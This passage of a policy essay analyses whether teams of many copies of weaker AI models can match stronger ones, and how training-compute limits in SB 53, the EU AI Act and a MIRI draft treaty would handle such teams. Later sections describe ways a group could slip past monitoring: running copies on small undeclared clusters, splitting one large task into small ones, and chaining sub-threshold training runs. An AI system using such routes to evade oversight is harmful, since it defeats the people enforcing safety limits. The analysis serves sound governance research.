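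The count depends on the prices used for the two models. Wang and colleagues priced Sol at OpenAI's list rates, including $20 per million output tokens. They ran Qwen on their own chips and charged each agent for a share of the hardware, at $4.54 per chip per hour. On most tasks, a 12-hour run cost $18.16 per agent, or about $182 for a team of ten, so the eight teams in the proof task cost about $1,450. When they instead priced Qwen at $2.50 per million output tokens, most runs became cheaper and the teams won six of the eight tasks.

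Neither method gives the true production cost of both models. OpenAI's list price presumably includes a profit margin, while the hardware price for Qwen does not. The calculation also covers only the models and leaves out scoring, which can be expensive. On the GPU programming tasks, each agent had its own high-end chip for the whole run just to test its programs, so a team of ten needed ten chips.

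Sol lost some of these comparisons because its runs varied so little. On the graph task, one Sol run scored 83.0 and the best of five scored only 84.6. The Qwen teams averaged 79.0, but the best of three reached 86.9. When the budget covered only one Sol run, Sol beat anything Qwen could do for the same price on this task. On the attention-layer program, Sol's runs varied more, and one reached 20.2, well above the 16.5 expected from the best of ten Qwen teams.

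The Qwen teams also needed a scorer to pick out their best result. Without one, a user would have to take whichever result came first. Sol would then win on the graph task, with an average of 83.0 against 79.0 for a Qwen team. A single Sol run also beat a single Qwen team on the proof task.

Some of the differences are also too small to be reliable. Wang and colleagues ran the teams only ten or eleven times per task, and Sol as few as five times. On the formal proof, the teams' scores had a standard deviation of 15.7 points, so a lead of about four points could easily disappear if the experiment were repeated.

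With a larger budget, Qwen could pass the any-cost standard on at least one more task. The best of ten teams scored 0.82 on the task of spreading a model across chips, compared with 0.78 for five Sol runs. But on a task on attacking a web browser, ten Qwen teams, totaling a hundred copies, got no further than the seventh of 16 milestones. Groups of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a stronger model than Qwen, reached the last milestone with no more than a hundred copies.

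In *CWE-bench*, which tests models on repairing security flaws, Flash solved 73.6 per cent of the tasks in at least one of four attempts. GPT-6 Astra's results over four attempts imply that a single attempt solved between 60 and 68 per cent on average. Four copies of a weaker model can therefore beat one run of a flagship model at repairing flaws, if the user has tests good enough to recognise a correct repair.

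### A small model trained to search in teams

The test with the largest difference in model size involved broad web searches. *WideSeek-R1* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams made up entirely of copies of a 4-billion-parameter model with a single copy of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. The 200 questions asked for tables of facts about many items. A lead agent divided each question among up to ten subagents at a time, which searched in parallel and reported back.

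The researchers scored single entries, whole rows and whole tables. The first two scores in the table below are F1 scores, which fall when an answer contains errors or leaves things out. The last column gives the share of tables that were entirely right.

| System | Single entries | Whole rows | Whole tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, one agent | 20.1 | 3.0 | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B, team | 31.2 | 8.4 | 0% |
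| Specially trained 4B model, one agent | 28.1 | 6.5 | 0.3% |
| Specially trained 4B model, team | 40.0 | 15.3 | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, one agent | 41.3 | 20.7 | 0.4% |

The claim that the small model matched R1 rests on the first column. The small model was well behind R1 on whole rows, and both systems got only about one table in 250 entirely right. For a user who needs complete and correct records, the team did not match R1, and neither system was much use.

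The trained team is also the wrong comparison for a permitted model that nobody may train further. Xu and colleagues trained their model for this teamwork on an equal mix of existing questions and new search tasks. They made the 20,000 new tasks with help from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a much stronger model. Without that training, the team closed about half of the gap to R1 on single entries and less than a third on whole rows. Its score also fell when the number of subagents rose to ten, probably because the untrained lead agent could not make sense of so many conflicting reports. The trained team was still improving at that size.

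R1 has almost 170 times as many parameters as the small model, but this ratio overstates the difference in running costs. R1 uses only about 37 billion parameters for each token, roughly nine times as many as the small model. Ten subagents that each take several turns could use as much computation as one copy of R1, so the parameter counts alone don't show that the team met the equal-cost standard.

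### Two scores on the same puzzle games

In Park and colleagues' experiment, five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 8.0 per cent of the ARC-AGI-3 games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra a score of 62.7 per cent on the same benchmark. The first figure is the share of games completed and the second is a benchmark score, so they do not show that the team got about an eighth of the way to Astra.

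The Sonnet teams played the 25 public games, and their score is the share of games that at least one member finished. Astra played a separate, semi-private set, and its score also depends on how many actions it needed compared with a typical person. Five agents exploring the same game can use up to five times as many actions as one, so scoring efficiency would probably lower a team's result even when it finished the game.

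The software around the models also differed. Sonnet ran in GitHub's Copilot, a coding tool. Astra ran in ARC Prize's standard harness (the program that connects a model to the games), where it kept only the notes it wrote. With a harness that preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations, Astra scored 99.9 per cent, 37 points higher than in the standard harness.

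OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol gained from similar changes, which kept its reasoning and condensed its history. Neither requires more training, so people could make the same changes to a permitted model. This would help each copy before anyone organised the copies into a team.

According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Sol scored 7.8 per cent with the standard harness. That is close to the Sonnet teams' 8.0 per cent, but the teams played different games from Sol, with different software and scoring, so the similarity doesn't show that five copies of Sonnet match Sol. A fair test would give the team and the stronger model the same games, software and scoring.

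Even so, the Sonnet teams seem to have done much worse than Astra on the hardest games. They never completed 21 of the 25, while Park and colleagues say that Astra now succeeds easily on the benchmark. But these teams had only five members and a limited number of moves, so the experiment doesn't show what a much larger group could do.

### Open problems in mathematics

Epoch AI tested several models on the 68 conjectures described in its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The conjectures are associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, and all were unsolved when the test began. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, chose them for their interest and difficulty. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, so a program could check the answers reliably. Each model had one attempt per problem, with up to $300 and 72 hours.

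GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none. The result suggests that Astra can solve problems that the other models usually can't, but it doesn't test many copies. For example, if a Sol agent had an even chance of solving each of Astra's two problems, it would fail at both a quarter of the time, but a group of ten such agents would almost certainly solve both.

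The agents could delegate work to subagents, but *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, cites an earlier benchmark of open conjectures where a set-up with this ability was no more accurate than a basic agent. Adamczewski and Bloom also had to correct Astra's costs, because its prices were not public during the test and their software used Sol's lower rates. After correction, Astra's unsuccessful attempts cost $545 to $572 each. They therefore excluded a third solution, which had cost $405.

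Epoch AI made further attempts with larger budgets but reports them only for Astra. Astra solved five of the conjectures at a total cost of more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original run. It solved one of them in all six attempts and another in all four. On 56 others, it failed in all 172 completed attempts. Astra therefore solved a few more conjectures with a few more attempts, but most remained unsolved.

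Requiring a Lean proof may also hide what a weaker model can do, since the model may find a correct argument but reach its spending limit before translating the argument into Lean. For an earlier Erdős problem, an 18-page proof became 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because the standard library lacked a result the proof relied on.

Anecdotal evidence suggests that weaker models can solve some problems that a stronger model solved first. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes a claim by Ryan Fedasiuk that Sol and Claude Fable both reproduced one of Astra's ten results in an ordinary chat window. Mowshowitz comments that the barrier is often just asking the right question. If so, part of Astra's apparent lead came from OpenAI's decision to try those problems. But unlike OpenAI, the people who repeated the work knew beforehand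 that AI could find a solution.

By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's web page for the benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved. Many of the solutions came from an OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. These proofs were not part of the fixed-budget test, so the total doesn't show how much was due to a better model and how much to a larger effort.

### How large a gap copies have closed

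In most of the successful comparisons, the stronger model was larger or more expensive than the weaker one, but not much newer. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct and GPT-4o came out within about two months of each other in 2024. Qwen3-4B, the base model for the trained search team, was about three months newer than the much larger R1. Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-5.6 Sol both came out in 2026.

A new small model benefits from recent advances in training. It may learn from better data, or from answers written by a larger model, and can end up better than a large model from a few years earlier. A permitted model would get none of these later improvements. So if a team of new small models matches a large model of the same age, that doesn't show that the same number of old models would match a new large model.

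In *GATE*, a hundredfold increase in inference can make up for a tenfold difference in training compute, which gives a rough way to convert extra copies into months of progress. If the leading developers quadrupled their training compute each year, a tenfold difference would represent about 20 months. Better training methods would reduce that figure, because a newer model would then be further ahead than its training compute suggests. The conversion also counts a hundred copies as a hundredfold increase in useful inference, which is doubtful where their attempts don't build on each other.

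A new model can quickly outperform its predecessor by a wide margin. With ARC Prize's standard harness, OpenAI's Sol scored 7.8 per cent and its successor, Astra, scored 62.7 per cent. OpenAI published its article on Sol's scores in July 2026 and began to release Astra in September. Nobody has reported whether any number of copies of Sol could reach Astra's score under the same conditions, or how many it would take.

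The kind of task seems to matter at least as much as the gap in ability between the models. Groups of weaker copies have matched a stronger model mainly on tasks where a program can score partial progress, as in the graph task, or where one copy already succeeds fairly often, as in repairing security flaws. They have done worse where success requires many difficult steps or an idea that a single copy rarely has. In Anthropic's search for software flaws, for example, a team of Claude Opus 4.8 copies found less than a sixth as many flaws as an equally large team of copies of the stronger Mythos Preview.

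### The comparison that is missing

None of these experiments compared thousands of copies of one model with a model several generations ahead. The Qwen teams that beat Sol at equal cost had at most 80 members in total on the three tasks with published scores. OpenAI used 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes, but they ran on its newest model.

The two Erdős problems that Astra solved within budget would suit such a test. Astra solved both on every attempt, and Lean can identify a correct proof among thousands of wrong ones. The models that Epoch AI tested were trained before anyone published a solution, and Epoch's software gives them no internet access. Running 1,000 copies of Sol on one problem, at $300 each, would cost $300,000, about a twentieth of what the Navier–Stokes run would have cost at public prices.

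If a single copy had a 1 per cent chance of success, 300 independent attempts would probably produce at least one success and would cost $90,000. If all 1,000 failed, the chance per attempt would probably be below 0.3 per cent. A second run in which the copies shared their findings could show whether a team can solve a problem that independent copies can't. Repeating both runs with older models would show how the number of copies needed grows with each generation.

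## What would a limit on frontier training have to say about running many copies?

Nobody knows how many copies of a permitted model would match a prohibited one, so anyone drafting a limit on training has to decide without that number how to treat groups of copies. Existing laws count only the computation used to build a model. The most detailed draft treaty does the same, though some of its rules on chips and research could also affect groups of copies.

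### What the laws and the draft treaty count

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, places duties on developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, a count that includes later fine-tuning. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the rules that focus on how leading developers build and release models. Running 10,000 copies of someone else's model would not make a company a frontier developer under this law.

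The EU AI Act has a lower threshold of $10^{25}$ operations. Its *Article 51* presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than that has "high impact capabilities", and the model's provider then has extra duties to assess and reduce risks. The European Commission can also classify a model by its measured capabilities, and it can change the threshold as technology improves. If a team of copies of a smaller model performed like a model above the threshold, the Commission might be able to use one of these powers. But the extra duties would fall on the model's provider, not on whoever assembled the team.

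Someone who modifies a model can also become its provider, but only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a law firm's summary of the Commission's 2025 guidelines. The Commission assumes such a change when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which is about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations for a model trained with $10^{25}$. A better orchestrator or a shared message board takes no training compute, so a team of copies could improve a great deal without getting closer to that threshold.

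MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would go much further. It would limit new training runs to $10^{24}$ operations and further training of existing models to $10^{23}$. Any run above $10^{22}$ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. The treaty defines a "training run" as any process that optimises a model's parameters, which include its weights. Running copies of a model doesn't change its parameters, so it doesn't count as a training run, however many copies there are.

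People could also keep using models that already exceed the limit. MIRI's researchers estimate that 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than $10^{24}$ operations by mid-2025, and they don't think anyone could stop people from using the ones whose weights are public. The best permitted model could therefore be much stronger than any the treaty would allow people to train.

### Clauses that might apply to a group

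The draft agreement also prohibits superintelligence "by any means". Its definition of AI as a "computational system" covers a team of copies, but it defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A team that only matched the next generation of models would fall well short of that and remain legal.

Its restrictions on research are less clear. The listed topics include better methods for training general-purpose systems, decentralised training and more efficient AI chips, but not better ways to organise copies. However, MIRI's researchers write in their notes that the restrictions would need to cover advances in inference algorithms. Cursor's redesign of its coding teams would probably be legal under the current list, but might not be if the restrictions were extended to cover those advances. A real treaty would have to settle this, because better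 organisation is one of the main ways a group of copies could improve during a ban.

The rules on chips come closest to limiting the size of a group of copies. Any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, which are widely used Nvidia AI chips, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips in different places count as one cluster if they have fast links or are "networked to perform workloads together". That wording might cover a team whose members exchange messages between several small sites. It is less likely to cover separate teams that never communicate, the arrangement that often gave Wang and colleagues their best results.

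Inspectors would monitor the declared facilities mainly to make sure nobody was training large models there. One method would be to limit the bandwidth between chips, because training needs much more of it than inference. This limit would hardly affect a team of agents. In OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run, all the agents together sent only about nine messages a second, an amount of text that a home internet connection could carry.

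### How many copies the hardware could run

Suppose that developers trained the permitted model with $10^{24}$ operations. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, and a common rule of thumb is to use 20 tokens per parameter. For a model with *N* parameters, this gives

$$6 \times N \times 20N = 120N^2 = 10^{24}$$

so *N* is about $9 \times 10^{10}$, or 90 billion. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a copy that writes 50 tokens a second needs about $10^{13}$ operations a second.

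A data centre that could complete a training run of $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations in 100 days performs about $6 \times 10^{19}$ operations a second. If a ban stopped it from training, it could run about six million copies instead. Chips are often less efficient when generating text, because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. At a tenth of the efficiency, the data centre could still run about 600,000 copies, 60 times as many as OpenAI used on Navier–Stokes.

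Smaller clusters could run large groups too. The table assumes that an H100 runs at half its maximum speed during training. The last column shows how hard MIRI's researchers think it would be to find a data centre of each size.

| H100 chips | Copies at training efficiency | Copies at a tenth of that | Finding the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 870 | 87 | Likely to be challenging |
| 1,000 | 54,000 | 5,400 | Unclear |
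| 10,000 | 540,000 | 54,000 | Probably easy |
| 100,000 | 5.4 million | 540,000 | Easy |

For agents that work on long tasks, the lower estimates are more realistic, because each copy needs memory for its own context. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. The weights, which all the copies can share, take up about 180 gigabytes. The remaining 1,100 or so would give 87 copies nearly 13 gigabytes each, but 870 copies only about 1.3 gigabytes each.

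Stronger permitted models would need more hardware to run. By the same rule of thumb, a model trained with $10^{26}$ operations has ten times as many parameters, and its weights would not fit on 16 H100s without compression. But developers often train smaller models on more data than the rule suggests, which makes copies cheaper to run.

### Whether anyone would notice

In the 80,000 Hours interview with Toby Ord, the host Rob Wiblin suggested that if the first superhuman AI needed enormous amounts of inference, the world would not have enough compute to run the many instances a rebellion would take. He found this somewhat reassuring. One could similarly argue that any group of copies large enough to undermine a ban would need so many chips that inspectors would easily find it.

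This argument is reasonable for millions of copies but weak for thousands. By the estimates above, 10,000 copies of the 90-billion-parameter model need only about 200 to 2,000 H100s. Even 16 chips, which nobody would have to declare, could run nearly as many agents as Wang and colleagues used in their largest comparisons. Ord also notes that users can spread inference over several locations much more easily than training, so watching the largest data centres would reveal less.

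Finding the chips would not show what they were being used for, either. A declared data centre could run thousands of copies for ordinary customers one day and switch them all to one dangerous problem the next. MIRI's researchers acknowledge that it is much easier to check that nobody is training a new model than to check that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work. They considered this gap acceptable in August 2025 because existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. They write that a ban introduced after models could do that would also need to control inference.

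Goemans and colleagues discuss how cloud companies might monitor inference by verifying customers' identities, scanning some of the work for signs of misuse, or looking for unusual amounts of computation. A search for software flaws might cause a sudden rise in use, but the researchers are unsure whether it would stand out from other work. They think combining the methods is more promising, for example by inspecting a customer's records only when an automated scan and a rise in use both suggest misuse. Privacy law could still prevent this, and someone who owned the chips would not need a cloud company.

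### Setting a lower threshold

A regulator could instead set the training threshold low enough to account for the performance that running many copies can add. Suppose it wants to prevent anything that performs like a model trained with $10^{26}$ operations, and it expects determined users to multiply inference by 10,000. By Ord's rule of thumb, the extra inference is worth 2.8 orders of magnitude of training, so the threshold would have to be about $1.6 \times 10^{23}$ operations. With Epoch AI's range of exchange rates, it would be between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$.

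The lowest of these figures would be very restrictive, since MIRI's researchers calculate that 16 H100s can perform $10^{22}$ training operations in about a week. A lower threshold would also not affect existing models. And if extra inference stopped helping, the exchange rate would no longer hold, and the regulator would have prohibited many models for no benefit.

Ord considers a two-level threshold that would cover all models above $10^{26}$ operations, as well as models above about $10^{24}$ whose developers have trained them to make good use of extra inference. He objects that this would be more complicated and harder to apply consistently. It might also amount to little more than a single lower threshold, because developers now commonly train models to reason at length.

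Adding inference to the training total would not solve the problem. With a 90-billion-parameter model, the Navier–Stokes agents' 130 billion tokens would take about $2.4 \times 10^{22}$ operations, or 2.4 per cent of what MIRI's draft would allow for training a new model. A limit low enough to prevent such an effort would also restrict popular chatbots, which can use as much computation helping people with recipes and homework.

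Ord's more basic objection is that training thresholds identify dangerous models, while the danger from extra inference depends on how people use a model. A threshold that included inference would have to regulate that use, which is harder. *Beyond Training* describes a growing view that training thresholds should remain as a first filter, with separate rules for inference. It also objects that proposals for such rules rarely address the technical methods that could enforce them.

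One reply to Ord is that limits on training would still achieve most of what a ban is meant to achieve. Goemans and colleagues discuss the objection that scaffolding and extra inference can only achieve what the underlying model allows. Many of the best-known successes used models at or near the frontier, including Big Sleep, a Google DeepMind agent that found a previously unknown software flaw. Goemans and colleagues answer that more people can do dangerous things as widely available systems improve, even if the best systems don't. Under a ban, stopping larger training runs would limit what the most capable groups could do, but good scaffolding would continue to spread because anyone who knows how to build it can copy it for free.

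### Testing groups before permitting a model

A regulator could also decide which models to permit by testing what groups of copies can do. Wang and colleagues warn that tests of single agents may understate the abilities of parallel teams. When the task was to attack a web browser, a lone Qwen agent reached an average of 3.75 out of 16 milestones and a team of ten reached 5.40, though neither came close to finishing.

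The result depends on the size of the group of agents, how it is organised and its budget. Goemans and colleagues therefore suggest asking what people with given resources could get a model to do within a given time. For a ban, evaluators might test what a criminal group could do with $100,000 in a week, or what a state could do with $10 million in three months. The second test would be expensive to run in full. Evaluators could extrapolate from smaller groups of agents, but the benefit of adding agents can change as a group grows.

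Someone might also invent a better way to organise copies after the test. Goemans and colleagues recommend testing models again as new methods appear. Retesting would help if people could use the model only through its developer, because the developer could restrict access. If the weights were already public, nobody could withdraw them. Tests of groups of copies would therefore be most useful before a developer released the weights, and a cautious regulator would have to allow for improvements that nobody had found yet.

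### Regulating the whole system

The rules could apply to the whole system, including the model, its tools and the number of copies. Goemans and colleagues propose that companies whose systems are much more capable than the underlying model should take some responsibility for the risks. They also suggest rules for organisations, such as an extra review before anyone uses a model with much more inference than usual. Most of the researchers work for Google DeepMind, which develops models and would benefit from sharing responsibility with the companies that build on them.

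This approach matches the danger most closely, because the copies act as a group. It is also the hardest to enforce, because a user can turn ten copies into a thousand in minutes, whereas training a model takes weeks or months. Goemans and colleagues accept that regulators would struggle to find the few important systems among a great many ordinary ones. They add that rules for organisations work poorly when the weights are public and may favour large companies that can afford to comply.

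A workable limit on running many copies might apply only to large groups of copies on monitored chips. Operators could need permission to put more than a certain number of copies on one task, and would have to keep records for inspectors. The rule would not cover small unmonitored clusters, and operators could try to disguise one large task as many small ones, but it would still make the largest efforts harder to hide.

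### When permitted copies do the research

The most serious problem for a limit on training is that permitted copies might discover how to train a stronger model with less computation. MIRI's researchers cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the training compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in less than six years a run of $10^{24}$ operations would match today's runs of $5 \times 10^{26}$. If groups of copies made the research three times as fast, this would take about two years. An unchanged threshold would then no longer prevent the models it was meant to prevent.

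The limit on unmonitored chips would weaken too. If algorithms improved threefold each year, states would have to lower it from 16 H100s to about five after a year, and to a single chip after two and a half years, to keep the same control.

For this reason, the draft treaty restricts research as well as training. To detect secret research, inspectors would rely heavily on interviewing researchers, tracking their employment and protecting whistleblowers, which is feasible because few people have the necessary skills. If copies of a model could do most of the work, a secret project would need fewer experts, so there would be fewer people to interview and fewer who might report it.

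Naam expects little from very large groups on the hardest problems. He thinks they could help search through possible settings for an AI system but would be much less useful for developing new concepts. He also estimates that the cycle in which AI improves AI is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. But a secret project would not need a self-sustaining cycle, because a single large saving in training compute could make the limit ineffective.

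A shortage of chips for experiments would probably slow such a project more. Copies can propose thousands of training methods, but testing them requires chips, and a method that works in a small run may fail in a larger one. Sixteen H100s could perform about ten test runs of $10^{21}$ operations in a week, and only if they ran no copies during that week. A state that secretly kept thousands of chips would be far less constrained.

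Copies can also help train a stronger model by producing its training data. Ord explains the method with AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind system that learned to play Go. A search program helped the model look many moves ahead, and the developers then trained the model to choose the resulting moves without the search. Repeating this made the model steadily stronger. Similarly, a team of copies could spend days solving hard problems, and a model could learn from their solutions to solve similar problems alone.

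Each round of learning would be a training run, so the limits in MIRI's draft would apply. But they count only the computation that changes the parameters, not what the copies used to find the solutions. It is also unclear whether separate runs would count as one. The definition of a training run includes "iterative self-play", which might cover repeated rounds, but it has no explicit rule for adding the computation of separate runs together. If they are counted separately, someone could train a model a hundred times with slightly less than $10^{22}$ operations each time and never need approval.

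The EU counts computation more strictly. The AI Act uses the cumulative total, which, according to one of its recitals, includes computation from all activities meant to improve a model before release, such as generating synthetic data. A treaty could do the same and count the copies' work towards any model that learns from it. Even with a 90-billion-parameter model, an effort as large as the Navier–Stokes run would then be enough to require the inspectors' approval before any training began.
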